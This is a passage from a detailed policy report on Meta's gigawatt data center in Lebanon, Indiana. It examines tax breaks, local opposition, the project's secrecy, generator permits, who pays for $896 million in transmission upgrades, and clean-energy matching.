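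The council approved the incentives about five months before Braun signed SEA 1, so the law can't explain why Lebanon courted Meta. But it does make those incentives more costly to the city, because waived taxes are harder to replace when money is short. An economist at Ball State University's Center for Business and Economic Research argued that Indiana's business taxes are now so low that local governments can no longer afford to cut them further for new companies.

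Several Indiana cities and Braun have turned against local tax breaks for data centers, according to Gerber (2026), in *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers*. Schools are also looking for money, with a record 38 districts planning to ask voters to raise or renew property taxes in November 2026, according to WBIW's *Record 38 Indiana school districts seek $500M in property tax referendums* (2026). Lebanon, which made its deal when companies still expected abatements, might get better terms today.

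### Is a data center a good use of the district?

Meta's campus is expected to provide far fewer jobs per acre than the state predicted for LEAP as a whole. The IEDC predicted more than 50,000 workers on about 9,000 acres, or between five and six per acre. Lilly expects more than 1,300 jobs on 800 acres, about 1.6 per acre. Meta expects about 300 permanent jobs on 1,500 acres, about 0.2 per acre. Meta also plans to invest less per acre than Lilly, about $7 million compared with $17 million.

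Officials reply that LEAP is a long-term project and is already producing benefits. Rodric Bray, the Republican leader of the state Senate, said that Lilly's investment alone would probably make the district a success. Todd Huston, the House speaker, predicted that in ten years people would see LEAP as a historic opportunity. He also noted that the state had mostly used one-time money, which did not commit it to the same spending every year. Gentry said that data centers are essential infrastructure for the modern economy, and that Meta's size helped make the new water supply possible for the rest of the district.

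The officials can fairly point out that most of LEAP had no tenant when Reich and colleagues investigated it in early 2025, and that no manufacturer had publicly sought Meta's site. DeLaney blamed the location, arguing that the state had chosen a place without enough water for industries such as microchip manufacturing. If he is right, the land might have stayed empty for years without Meta, with no return on what the state had paid for it.

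The reply is weaker on how much land Meta needed. The campus takes up about a sixth of the district, but its buildings will cover at most about 6% of the site. Meta may need some of the rest for power equipment, drainage or later expansion, but a manufacturer that comes to LEAP in ten years will have fewer large sites to choose from. More data centers could reduce the choice further. Lebanon now restricts them to LEAP's largest sites, according to an AI-generated summary of city records in GatherGov's *Real Estate Developments in Lebanon, IN* (2026). This keeps them out of the rest of the city, but any new ones would use the land best suited to big factories.

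## Why consumer advocates and residents object

Consumer advocates who object to the Lebanon campus worry mainly about electric bills, neighbors about living beside a huge industrial site, and people in Indianapolis about their water. A deal that satisfied one group might therefore do nothing for another. All three complain that officials committed to the project before the public knew enough to debate it.

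### Who the objectors are and what they want

The Citizens Action Coalition wants federal, state and local officials to halt new AI data centers until they have written rules to protect residents and the environment. In *AI Data Center Build-Out Creates Unprecedented Risk to Hoosiers* (2026), it also argues that data centers should pay 100% of the costs they cause, because if one paid only 80%, other customers would have to cover the rest.

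Full payment might not end CAC's opposition, though. In February 2026, Inskeep argued that no AI data center can be sustainable, because demand is growing too fast for clean power to keep up. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that the Hoosier Environmental Council, a statewide group, has joined CAC in asking local governments for moratoriums. In Lebanon, the council has focused on air pollution from engines that would power the campus before it connects to the grid.

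Some Boone County residents object to both the use of public money and the changes near their homes. Brian Daggy, who lives next to part of the LEAP District, questioned the 50% property tax abatement and told WRTV that "we don't gain much in the long run." At a Lebanon council meeting in September 2025, Jody Stewart warned of possible legal action if the city used taxpayers' money improperly. Council members replied that their lawyers had not advised them to do anything, according to Citizen Portal.

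Indianapolis residents and councillors object to the water plan because Lebanon's new supply will draw on sources that serve their city. They have no vote in Lebanon, and their city gets none of the property tax from the campus.

### Secrecy and consent

Residents have the most influence over a data center before their officials approve it. In September 2025, Google withdrew a 400 MW proposal in Indianapolis after CAC spent more than six months helping residents organize against it. Lebanon residents had no comparable chance, because the city didn't name Meta until the day the council approved the incentives, about two years after work on the deal began.

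Mayor Gentry deserves some credit for the disclosure. He told IBJ that Meta was "not totally comfortable" with it, but he had insisted that approving such a large investment by an unknown company "isn't something my community is comfortable with." Without that, the council might have voted on an anonymous project. Still, residents learned the name too late to look into Meta's record elsewhere or organize before the vote.

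Until then, the city and others had used the code name "Project Domino" to keep the developer's identity secret, according to WISH-TV's *Meta proposes $800 million data center in Lebanon*. Meta also used a shell company, Orla, LLC, which received the land under the closed county roads. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* lists Orla as a confirmed front company for Meta's data centers.

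Orla's name stayed in use after Meta's role became public. In the summer of 2026, months after the groundbreaking, the state invited comments on a draft air permit for the data center. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026) names Orla as the applicant and doesn't mention Meta, so a resident searching the state's notices for Meta's name would have missed it.

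No nondisclosure agreement for the Lebanon project appears to be public, but such agreements are common enough elsewhere to make one plausible. The Indiana Daily Student's *The billion-dollar neighbor coming to Morgan County* reports that every commissioner in that Indiana county signed one with shell companies during Google's negotiations. In Ohio, Hunterbrook Media found almost identical agreements in two towns where it had linked the developers to Meta. Gentry had to press Meta before naming it, which also suggests that the city felt bound in some way, but officials may have agreed only informally to keep quiet.

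Niki Kelly of the Indiana Capital Chronicle reported that complete details on water, electricity and community investments came out only on the day of the groundbreaking, more than 14 months after the council had approved the incentives. She called Meta's involvement "the worst kept secret in Indiana" by then. Officials can point out that the public has had several chances to comment since November 2024. The plan commission and council discussed the project at open meetings. Before the vote on the road closures, city staff posted the plans online and wrote to property owners within 400 feet, farther than the 300 feet the law requires.

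CAC says it has no access to the agreement between Meta and Wabash Valley Power Alliance, so it can't tell who will ultimately pay for most of the $896 million in transmission upgrades it attributes to the campus. Companies have ordinary reasons for confidentiality, such as hiding their plans from competitors or preventing landowners from raising prices, but those reasons weakened once Meta had bought the site and announced the size of the campus. Meta may still want to keep its power price private while it negotiates with other utilities, but it could disclose who pays for the upgrades without revealing that price.

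The secrecy matters more because many of the people who bear the risk can't enforce Meta's promises. Lebanon can enforce its own agreement with the company, and Wabash Valley can enforce the power contract. A family whose electric bill rises is not a party to either agreement and normally couldn't sue over it. Boone REMC's customers can at least pressure the cooperative they own, but customers of other utilities don't have that option. Publishing the contracts would let all of these people check whether Meta's public promises are legally binding, though it would not give them a right to sue.

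### Noise, traffic and farmland

CAC says that data center fans, cooling equipment and generators can make noise around the clock, and that neighbors of some data centers have recorded 65 decibels into the night. It cites the Boston University School of Public Health, which associates that level with a higher risk of high blood pressure and heart attacks. Nobody can yet measure the noise from the finished Lebanon campus, which at nearby homes will depend on their distance from it and the equipment Meta installs.

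The state's environmental agency has no authority over noise, so neighbors will have to rely on local officials to limit it. Gentry told WTHR that the project met the city's "very high standards, high buffers for protection of neighbors." A decibel limit at the property line, with published readings once the first buildings open, would let neighbors check whether those standards work.

Traffic will probably be worst during construction, when far more people will work at the site than after it opens. The road closures will outlast construction. The council gave up about 1.3 miles of road, including about 1,800 feet of County Road 325 West and 5,200 feet of County Road 400 West. City staff said two other north–south roads would stay open for residents north of the site. More closures could follow south of State Road 32 after the state straightens a curve there.

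The campus also takes up a lot of former farmland. Its southern border alone is more than two miles long, according to *Impact and Policy Data Centers in Indiana and Surrounding States* (Inskeep, 2026). But the state had already set this land aside for industry, and another tenant would also have ended farming there, so the complaint about lost farmland is largely about LEAP.

The campus could also affect neighboring farms. Inskeep argues that nitrogen oxides from generators help form ground-level ozone, which harms crops, and that waste heat can warm nearby land. He cites measurements taken 100 to 500 meters downwind of a medium-sized data center, where the air was 1.3–1.6°F warmer on average and up to 4°F warmer at times. Arizona State University researchers took the measurements around Phoenix, so the results may not apply to Indiana. Lebanon's campus will release much more heat than a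 medium-sized data center, but some of the warmest air may stay over Meta's own land because the buildings will cover little of it.

Meta has responded to local concerns mainly with money, which may help many families in the county but won't reduce noise for people living next to the campus. In February it promised $1 million a year for 20 years to help Boone County families with energy costs. In August, Zuckerberg announced a $1 billion fund for the US communities where Meta owns and operates data centers. Francis Brennan, a public affairs manager at Meta, told Gerber that local needs would shape the programs. Andrea Kern, who leads the Boone Economic Development Corporation, said the company had already "demonstrated its commitment to being a good community partner," but local officials had few details about the fund.

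### Generators and the air permits

The campus may have diesel generators for emergencies and gas engines for everyday power until the grid connection is ready. Orla has applied for a permit to build and operate the data center as a new source of air pollution. The state's notice doesn't give the number of diesel generators or the expected emissions.

Other Indiana sites give a rough idea of how many diesel generators a gigawatt campus might need. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle would have 909 of them, with a combined capacity of 2,400 MW and more than 6.1 million gallons of fuel on site, if the state approves its latest request, CAC reports. At the same average size, backing up 1,000 MW in Lebanon would take about 380:

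2,400 MW ÷ 909 generators = 2.64 MW each

1,000 MW ÷ 2.64 MW = about 380 generators

Meta could choose larger generators or decide not to back up the whole campus. It could also start with a small number and ask for more as it adds phases. Google started with 34 generators in Fort Wayne and asked for another 228 in September 2026 (Green, 2026, *Google says it needs more emergency generators*). In between, the state approved 140 more despite hours of public comment (Green, 2026, *IDEM grants Google data center developers permits for additional emergency generators*). Residents who judge the Lebanon campus by its first permit may therefore underestimate how many generators it will eventually have.

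The gas engines have drawn more criticism. The Hoosier Environmental Council (2026) told its members in August that Meta had applied to use 65 of them, with a total capacity of about 130 MW, as its primary source of power. That is about 13% of the campus's planned capacity. The council doesn't expect the campus to connect to the grid until late 2027 or later, around the time Meta hopes to open the first phase.

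The engines probably fall under a separate draft permit for a power station run by Life Cycle Power. Its address in another notice from the Indiana Department of Environmental Management differs from Orla's only by two swapped digits. Comments on both draft permits closed on August 10, 2026.

The Hoosier Environmental Council argues that the engines would emit far more nitrogen oxides, carbon dioxide and formaldehyde than a conventional gas plant of similar size. It also fears they would be less reliable than the grid, so the diesel generators would have to run more often. The group says the department's leaders confirmed that a gas engine failure counts as an emergency, during which diesel generators can run under much looser rules. It says diesel generators at a data center in Virginia ran for 24 hours straight after the on-site power failed.

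Running the engines for a few months while the first buildings open would be a much smaller problem for Lebanon than running them for several years while Meta waits for new transmission lines. A permit that required Meta to stop using the engines once the grid connection was ready would address much of the concern.

### Opposition across Indiana

Developers have proposed about 60 large data centers in Indiana over two years, by CAC's count. Inskeep's two presentations in 2026 show how the proposals have fared:

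| Status | January 13, 2026 | June 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 31 | 31 |
| Under construction or operating | 5 | 7 |
| Withdrawn or defeated | 13 | 18 |
| Total given by CAC | 49 | 57 |

The June categories add up to 56, one fewer than the total. CAC sometimes calls all 18 failed proposals "defeated," but developers withdrew some of them, and some may have failed for business reasons. Still, almost a third of the proposals had failed, so approval was far from automatic.

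Restrictions have spread even faster, from four county moratoriums in February to 20 counties with moratoriums or bans by July, according to Inskeep. Anderson (2026), in *Nearly a third of Indiana counties have moved to restrict data centers*, also counted new ordinances regulating the industry. Wabash County added a temporary moratorium in August, according to the Wabash County Board of Commissioners' *Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

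Opponents of data centers don't always agree with CAC about energy, since CAC wants much more renewable power. Marshall County permanently banned data centers and also placed strict limits on solar farms and battery storage, according to Giant FM's *Marshall County commissioners enact permanent ban on data centers*. The county seems more concerned with how developers use rural land than with expanding renewable power.

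In Indianapolis, the City-County Council voted 23–1 on August 10 to block new data centers through 2027. The Metropolitan Development Commission gave final approval nine days later, according to Mirror Indy's *Indianapolis data center moratorium passes Metropolitan Development Commission* (2026). The council wanted more time to work on rules for noise, water and electricity. The moratorium doesn't stop three projects the city had already approved, Mirror Indy reported.

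### What Boone County and Lebanon have decided

Boone County adopted its own moratorium about four months after Meta broke ground. The county's plan commission voted 6–0 in May to request a one-year pause (Schell, 2026, *Certification of Recommendation*). The three county commissioners approved it unanimously on June 15 (Boone County Board of Commissioners, 2026, *Minutes of the June 15, 2026 Meeting*).

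Boone County's moratorium on new data centers runs through June 15, 2027, and applies only outside city and town boundaries, according to WRTV's *Boone County approves moratorium on new data centers* (2026). The county wants time to study how data centers affect farming, utilities and its rural character, and to update its planning rules. Hoodline's *Boone County Slams Brakes on Data Centers for a Year* (2026) reported that county officials have said the moratorium won't affect Meta's site.

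At the same meeting, the commissioners rezoned four agricultural properties for light industry at Eli Lilly's request, so they were not turning against industry in general. They seem to see data centers as a separate problem, perhaps because a drug factory brings more jobs for the land it uses.

The county is also revising its long-term land use plan and scheduled a workshop with public comment for November 19, according to Boone County Government's *Boone County Commissioners Approve Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). The plan could affect where developers can build after the moratorium ends. Lebanon is more permissive than the county but still limits data centers to the largest sites in LEAP.

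Elected and appointed officials made these decisions without a referendum. Lebanon last elected its mayor and council in 2023, a year before the city named Meta. The next city election, in 2027, will be voters' first chance to judge the officials who approved the project, but much of the first phase should be built by then.

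## Who pays for the electricity and the new transmission lines

Meta has promised to pay for the energy its campus uses, and the local cooperative expects it to pay for equipment that serves only the campus. It is much less clear who will pay for high-voltage lines that the campus needs but other customers will also use. CAC puts the cost of these upgrades at $896 million and expects customers of Duke Energy and AES Indiana, two investor-owned utilities, to pay $219 million of that. The contract that might show who will pay most of the rest is private.

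### How a 1 GW customer joins the grid

A large customer first needs a supply contract. In MISO's region, the utilities that sell electricity to customers usually work directly with large new customers, and the states oversee whether those utilities have enough power. MISO's *Answer of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, Inc* (2026) describes this arrangement to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator of wholesale power and transmission. In Lebanon, Boone REMC sells the power to Meta and buys it from Wabash Valley Power Alliance, so all three had to agree on the source of the gigawatt.

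Bill Conley, Boone REMC's chief executive, calls the result a "bring your own energy" type of agreement. Conley (2026) told members in *Answering your questions about growth and power supply* that Meta is investing in a carbon-free power source to meet the campus's expected demand. If that source produces less than the campus uses in a given hour, Wabash Valley will have to get the difference elsewhere. The contract has to specify who pays when that extra power is expensive.

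Wabash Valley then asks MISO whether the grid can carry the load. MISO reviews most projects once a year, but a utility that needs to start building sooner can request an expedited review. Wabash Valley requested one for LEAP, apparently in early 2025, when it raised the district's expected demand from 600 MW to 1,200 MW. IBJ reported that the utility planned to build more than 30 miles of new line, a substation and other equipment, and to connect them to existing lines in Whitestown.

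Wabash Valley aimed to have this work in service by June 2029, more than a year after Meta hopes to open its first buildings. The gas engines near the campus would help fill the gap. Half would be installed immediately and the rest possibly in May 2027, according to Citizens Action Coalition's *Citizen Power* (2026). Wabash Valley also expected to finish an earlier set of upgrades, for the first 600 MW, by the end of 2026. If it does, the campus may be able to draw some power from the grid well before 2029.

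MISO tests each request on a computer model of the grid. It adds the new demand, removes a line or another component, and checks whether the remaining equipment would overload or the voltage would fall too low. It then repeats the test with a second component removed. If the new demand causes a problem, the utilities need a corrective action plan, which may involve equipment some distance from the site.

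These additional fixes can be expensive. In MISO's *Expedited Project Review Results and Recommendation* (2025), a 90 MW customer in Illinois needed a $24.1 million connection, plus $20 million of work elsewhere on the grid to support the voltage and strengthen two lines. Similar problems probably explain why CAC's total for Lebanon includes Duke and AES Indiana, even though neither will sell Meta power for the campus.

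The next step is to divide the cost among utilities. In the Illinois case, MISO classified the connection as an "Other" project and the additional fixes as Baseline Reliability Projects. FERC (2019) described both types as local projects, which MISO includes in its plan without selecting them for regional cost sharing. Utilities in the pricing zone where the equipment is located generally pay for it, roughly in proportion to their customers' share of peak demand.

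Finally, each utility recovers its share from customers. It can charge the large customer directly if a contract or tariff allows this, or spread the cost across everyone's rates. Duke operates parts of its Indiana system jointly with Wabash Valley and the Indiana Municipal Power Agency, according to Power Technology. Duke's customers could therefore pay for some of Wabash Valley's spending through shared transmission charges, and vice versa.

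### Checking the $896 million

CAC divides the cost of the upgrades as follows:

| Who pays, by CAC's count | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wabash Valley Power Alliance | $627 million |
| Duke customers | $210 million |
| AES Indiana customers | $9 million |
| Unexplained | $50 million |
| **Total given by CAC** | **$896 million** |

The three named shares add up to $846 million, which is $50 million less than CAC's total. The missing amount might belong to a fourth utility, or it might be a typing error, since the sum would match if Wabash Valley's share were $677 million instead of $627 million. CAC doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't list the projects behind its total, which makes the figures hard to match with the entries in MISO's plans.

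Wabash Valley's requests allow a partial check of CAC's $896 million figure. Wabash Valley expected the upgrades for the first 600 MW to cost $222 million, but gave no estimate when it doubled the request. If CAC's figure covers both stages, the upgrades for twice as much power would cost about four times as much. That is possible, because the first stage may have used up most of the spare capacity on existing lines.

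It would still be expensive by the standards of other large customers in MISO's region. The expedited projects MISO recommended in December 2025 included connections for two 1,000 MW customers, one in Illinois and one in Missouri.

| Project | New demand | Cost of upgrades | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Point, Missouri | 1,000 MW | $99 million | $99,000 |
| Pontoon Beach, Illinois | 1,000 MW | $104 million | $104,000 |
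| LEAP, first request | 600 MW | $222 million | $370,000 |
| LEAP, if CAC's total covers both requests | 1,200 MW | $896 million | $747,000 |

Location probably explains much of the gap. The Missouri project, for example, would route two existing high-voltage lines into a new switching station, whereas LEAP needs more than 30 miles of new line. Indiana chose the LEAP site and began buying land there before it knew how much power the tenants would need, and that choice accounts for part of the cost of the lines.

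Meta may also not be responsible for the whole $896 million. Erin Sweitzer, an IEDC spokeswoman, told IBJ that the additional power was for both Eli Lilly and Meta. If the cost were divided by each company's share of the 1,200 MW, Meta's 1,000 MW would account for about $747 million and Lilly for about $149 million. This split is crude because one large customer can trigger an upgrade that a smaller one would not have needed. Still, CAC's description of all the upgrades as "for the Meta data center" seems too simple.

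In early 2026, RTO Insider's *MISO Fields 50 Expedited Tx Project Requests, Recommends Several* (2026) described an Indiana substation project that may involve the same upgrades. The project led to five related reliability projects costing several hundred million dollars, and members of MISO's planning process questioned how MISO would allocate the cost. The size fits Lebanon, but the timing doesn't fit well because the substation was part of MISO's 2026 planning cycle, and Wabash Valley had asked for expedited review specifically to avoid waiting for approval in 2026. The substation project could be a later request for LEAP or be meant for another Indiana data center, so the report neither confirms nor contradicts CAC's figure.

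The question of who pays also applies to other transmission projects in the region. E&E News' *Central US grid operator approves $12B transmission build-out* reported that 49 expedited projects made up $5 billion of MISO's $12.3 billion plan, an average of about $102 million each. According to Energy Central, MISO's 2026 plan had grown to more than $15 billion by June, with nearly $6 billion of that due to growing demand. Claire Wayner, an analyst at the energy research group RMI, argued that existing customers pay for such projects even when a large new customer is clearly the reason for them.

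### What Meta has promised to pay

Meta has promised to pay "the full costs for energy used by the data center," according to Clinton County Daily News' *Meta Breaks Ground on New $10B Data Center Campus at LEAP*. This clearly covers the electricity and may cover delivering it, but it doesn't clearly cover rebuilding a Duke line that serves thousands of other customers and would have been adequate without the campus.

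Conley told Boone REMC's members that large users pay up front for facilities that serve only them, such as dedicated transformers and substations. He also said the agreement with Meta includes "significant financial protections and guarantees" to keep project costs off members' bills, even if Meta delays, scales back or abandons the project.

This is good evidence that Boone REMC considered the risk, because Conley runs one of the organizations in the agreement and answers to its customers. But he was speaking only about Boone REMC's members, and he didn't say what would happen if Meta finished the campus, ran it for ten years and then left.

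Conley compares the shared high-voltage lines to a toll road. Wabash Valley is building them as part of its Central Indiana Grid Expansion, and other utilities that use them will pay fees that offset the cost. This helps Boone REMC's members, but the money comes from the other utilities' customers. The arrangement is fair if those utilities need the lines for their own growth, but if the lines are mainly for Meta, the fees shift some of Meta's costs to customers who had no part in the agreement.

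Local grid projects are fairly easy to trace to one data center, but it is harder to tell who benefits from regional upgrades, according to an expert cited in *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026). The same dispute arose over Google's data center in Monrovia, southwest of Indianapolis. AES Indiana and state regulators said Google would pay for an entire $737 million project, but a consumer group worried that other customers could still have to pay for $74 million in transmission upgrades (Cassel, 2026, *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia*).

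Even a very strict contract would not cover every cost, because many data centers needing power at once can raise the price of electricity and equipment for everyone. CAC reports that the cost of building a gas power plant has risen 66%. It also cites PJM's independent market monitor, which attributed $9.3 billion in extra capacity costs to data centers in 2025–26. PJM is the grid operator to the east, and Lebanon is in a separate market, MISO, so this figure doesn't measure the campus's effect. Meta's new power source should offset some of the pressure on prices if it adds supply that nobody would otherwise have built.

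### Who oversees the rates

FERC regulates MISO's transmission charges and the wholesale rates Wabash Valley charges its member cooperatives. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (IURC) regulates what Duke and AES Indiana charge households and businesses. Indiana allows local electric cooperatives to withdraw from the IURC's rate regulation, and most have, leaving their rates to boards elected by their members.

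Boone REMC also has a say in Wabash Valley's decisions through representation on its board, as Conley (2025) told members in *Our side of the growth story*. This matters because purchased power makes up two-thirds of Boone REMC's expenses.

The public can learn more about an investor-owned utility's plans than about Wabash Valley's contract with Meta. When Duke or AES Indiana brings a case to the IURC, groups such as CAC can intervene and examine the evidence, although CAC complains that utilities often redact important information. Most of what the public knows about the Lebanon contract comes from Conley, who says Meta is helping to secure its own power, paying up front for dedicated equipment and providing guarantees. He has not published the price, the length of the contract, the minimum payment or how shared transmission costs are treated.

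Indiana's 2025 law on large electricity customers, House Enrolled Act 1007 (HEA 1007), probably adds little protection here. Some supporters have said it makes data centers pay at least 80% of the cost of new power plants that serve them, but CAC disputes this because utilities can choose not to use the law. The northern Indiana utility NIPSCO, for example, set up a separate company to serve data centers instead.

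It is unclear whether a cooperative such as Wabash Valley could use HEA 1007. Even if it could, the 80% figure applies to power plants, while the $896 million is for transmission. The law also works through cases at the IURC, which doesn't set Wabash Valley's wholesale rates. More broadly, Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2026), a group that promotes transmission, warned that state rules may be unable to control transmission pricing, even in states with special rates for large customers.

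Voluntary promises don't give customers protection they can enforce. Governor Braun and 22 other governors signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is supposed to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills. Large technology companies had already signed it, and so did Duke and AES Indiana's parent company. CAC points out that the pledge is not binding. Critics of Meta's pledge in Louisiana made the same complaint (Lowe, 2026, *Critics call Meta’s ratepayer protection pledge a ‘meaningless piece of paper’*). A company that intends to keep such a promise could put it in a contract that regulators or customers can enforce.

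### What $210 million would cost Duke's customers

A utility usually borrows or raises money to build a line, then recovers the cost over the decades the line is in use. Customers also pay a return on the part they have not yet paid off. To see what this could mean for the $210 million that CAC assigns to Duke's customers, assume that:

- Duke recovers the cost evenly over 40 years.
- It collects 8% a year on the remaining balance, to cover interest, profit and income tax.
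- Duke has 800,000 household customers in Indiana, who together pay 40% of the cost. Businesses pay the rest.
- Neither Meta nor any other utility contributes, and maintenance costs nothing extra.

The first year's cost would then be:

$210 million ÷ 40 = $5.25 million

8% × $210 million = $16.8 million

$5.25 million + $16.8 million = about $22 million

Households would pay 40% of this, or about $11 each in the first year. The yearly charge would fall as customers paid off the balance. Over 40 years, all customers would pay a total of about $554 million, more than two and a half times the cost of the upgrades. Each household would pay about $277. Meta's bill-assistance fund would not help most of these households because it is only for families in Boone County.

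Duke's customers may have to pay for several data center projects at once, and the charges could add up. Utilities and their regulators can easily treat each charge as too small to worry about, because few households would notice an extra dollar a month.

### Duke's customers and the Jeffersonville site

Meta's smaller Indiana data center, in Jeffersonville, may already have led to such a charge. According to CAC, Duke is charging all its Indiana customers for $216 million in network upgrades for the site. That equals more than a quarter of the $800 million Meta is investing there. CAC says the charge comes from a Duke case at the IURC about a fee that lets Indiana utilities recover grid improvement costs between full rate reviews.

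Under the assumptions above, the $216 million would also add about $11 to each household's bills in the first year. Duke's share of the Lebanon upgrades would bring the total for Meta's two sites to about $22 per household that year.

Duke also made a deal that lets Meta buy power for Jeffersonville from other suppliers and on the wholesale market. If CAC's account is right, Meta can pay for all of its electricity there while Duke's other customers pay for the grid work. This is the main reason to doubt that a promise about "energy" covers transmission.

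Jeffersonville is a better guide to Duke's $210 million share in Lebanon than to Wabash Valley's $627 million, because Duke could try to recover the cost of the Lebanon upgrades in much the same way. Wabash Valley has a different regulator and its own agreement with Meta, under which Meta may well pay more of the cost.

In Jeffersonville, the data center may leave little grid capacity for others at first. CAC says any other large development in the county would have to go elsewhere or wait at least five years for new electrical infrastructure. Duke could argue that its upgrades will make the grid stronger for everyone.

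### How a large customer could lower other bills

The utilities' best argument is that a new customer also helps pay the fixed costs of the existing grid. Conley reported that Boone REMC's meter count grew 24% from 2020 to 2024, while its controllable expenses per member fell 24%.

Growth explains only part of that result. If the cooperative's controllable expenses had stayed the same, spreading them over 24% more meters would have cut the cost per meter by about 19%, so Boone REMC must also have reduced some expenses. The figures also leave out purchased power, which the campus could affect most. Thousands of new homes and small businesses are also less risky than one enormous customer, because they won't all leave at once.

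Entergy, the utility that serves Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, makes a similar argument with much larger numbers. It projects that Meta's payments toward Entergy's system costs will save other customers about $650 million under a 15-year agreement and another $2 billion over 20 years under a newer one, according to Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026). But The Center Square found that other customers would still pay $470 million of the more than $3 billion in infrastructure for the campus, including a 60-mile transmission line.

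Both sides can be right, depending on the size of the upgrades. Imagine a pricing zone where existing customers use 7,000 MW at peak times and pay $300 million a year for transmission. A new data center joins and pays the same rate per megawatt as everyone else. The upgrades cost 10.5% of their price in the first year, as in the Duke example. These are invented figures for the zone, but they show how the outcome can change:

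| Cost of upgrades | Data center's demand | Total yearly cost | Existing customers pay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $210 million | 1,000 MW | $322 million | $282 million | $18 million less |
| $210 million | 300 MW | $322 million | $309 million | $9 million more |
| $896 million | 1,000 MW | $394 million | $345 million | $45 million more |
| $896 million | 300 MW | $394 million | $378 million | $78 million more |

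In this example, a full-size data center lowers other customers' bills only if the upgrades cost less than about $408 million. If it opens in stages, those customers may pay more for years before they benefit. Meta could prevent this by paying for the upgrades directly. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid similarly concluded that new demand doesn't have to raise rates, but that the result depends on planning, grid conditions and how regulators allocate the cost.

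If most of the $896 million is in one zone, sharing it at the ordinary rate could easily leave existing customers worse off. But the lines may prevent power failures or let Wabash Valley avoid other projects, and the table doesn't include those benefits. MISO or Wabash Valley could settle part of the dispute by publishing which upgrades the region would have needed without Meta.

### If Meta uses less than it ordered

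The utilities have to build for the full gigawatt before Meta has finished or even started some of its buildings, so customers could end up paying for idle equipment if Meta cancels later phases.

CAC argues that investor-owned utilities, which include Duke and AES Indiana, have a reason to build too much because they earn a return on what they spend. Wabash Valley and Boone REMC are nonprofit cooperatives, and Conley (2025) told members in *Responsible planning supports reliable power* that neither "answers to distant shareholders." But they also have no shareholders to absorb a loss. If Meta's payments fell short, the cooperatives' members would have to make up the difference, unless Wabash Valley could earn enough from other users of the lines.

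Many utilities now protect themselves with special rates for large customers. EPRI, an electricity research institute, lists the main terms as contract length, minimum bills, collateral and exit fees. Wabash Valley's $627 million share shows why these terms matter. On the same assumptions as the Duke example, it would cost about $66 million in the first year, though Wabash Valley, as a nonprofit cooperative, might need a lower return.

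**Minimum bills** make a customer pay for most of the capacity it ordered, even if it doesn't use it. Suppose Meta would owe the whole $66 million if it used 1,000 MW, but it used only 400 MW. If it paid only for what it used, it would pay about $26 million, leaving $40 million for others to pay. With a minimum bill set at 80% of the capacity it ordered, Meta would pay about $53 million, leaving $13 million.

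If Meta leaves, the length of its contract and the exit fee determine who pays. After 15 years, customers would still owe about $392 million on a $627 million transmission project whose cost is recovered over 40 years. If Meta left after four years, the length of its first lease at Hyperion, they would owe about $564 million. The exit fee would need to cover the remaining balance, minus whatever other users of the lines could reasonably pay.

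Who pays is already an issue in Louisiana. Fortune (2026) reported that Entergy's contracts with Meta last 15 years, and that critics fear other customers will have to pay for ten gas plants, costing nearly $11 billion, if Meta needs less power after that. Entergy emphasizes that Meta is paying for the projects, but even if Meta pays throughout the contracts, a large bill could remain when they end.

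**Collateral** is money or a guarantee that the utility can use if the customer doesn't pay. It matters in Lebanon because Meta has used a separate company, Orla, LLC, for land and permits there. A long contract with a company that owns few assets would offer little protection without a guarantee from Meta itself. If Meta later sold most of the campus to investors, that guarantee would need to remain in force after the sale.

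Meta could probably afford strict terms. CAC cites an estimate that a 1,000 MW data center served by another Indiana utility would pay about $493 million a year for power. The first-year cost of Wabash Valley's upgrades would add about 13% to such a bill.

Other developers have paid for grid work directly. QTS, a data center company, is paying a transmission company $55 million to finish a line for its 1 GW campus in Iowa four months early, and Microsoft is responsible for nearly $40 million in construction costs for a substation and lines in Wyoming, according to Energy Central. Both sums are much smaller than Lebanon's, but they show that utilities can charge a developer for transmission without adding the cost to everyone's rates.

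A data center can also reduce the need for new lines by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain. Southwest Power Pool, a neighboring grid operator, now offers temporary service for up to seven years to large customers that agree to this, and MISO is developing a limited service of its own. In Lebanon, such an agreement could save money on transmission, but Meta might have to run its diesel generators more often to keep the computers on.

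Duke's and AES Indiana's customers need separate protection. Even if Meta guaranteed every dollar that Wabash Valley spent, Duke could still ask the IURC to let it recover $210 million from its own customers. To prevent that, Meta would have to pay Duke for the upgrades, or the IURC would have to refuse Duke's request.

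## Whether the power will be clean

Meta has promised to match 100% of the Lebanon campus's energy use with clean energy. It can keep that promise by buying enough clean electricity over a year, whichever power plants supply the site. The four Indiana projects it cites would cover about an eighth of the finished campus's use, and Meta seems to have signed contracts for them mainly for other data centers. The rest may come from a carbon-free source that Boone REMC's chief executive has mentioned but not named.

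### How annual matching works

A wind or solar farm can sell its electricity and, separately, a certificate for each megawatt-hour it produces. Nobody can trace power through the grid to a particular customer, so companies use certificates to claim renewable energy. A company that obtains one certificate for every megawatt-hour it uses in a year can say it has matched 100% of its use.

Meta gets certificates through two main kinds of contract. In a power purchase agreement, it commits to a price for a plant's electricity for many years, usually with the certificates included. In an environmental attributes purchase agreement, it buys only the certificates, and the developer sells the electricity to someone else.

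Meta's data center in South Carolina shows how this can work where a cooperative supplies the power. A wholesale cooperative will buy the electricity from a new 100 MW solar project for its 19 members, and Meta will get the renewable energy certificates, according to EnergyTech's *Meta's First Data Center in South Carolina Spurs New 100-MW Silicon Ranch*.

Hourly matching is stricter because the clean power has to be produced in the same hour that the customer uses electricity. Suppose Meta matched the Lebanon campus with solar power alone. At a 90% load factor, the campus would draw 900 MW on average. Solar farms that average 25% of their capacity would need to be four times that size:

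900 MW ÷ 0.25 = 3,600 MW of solar

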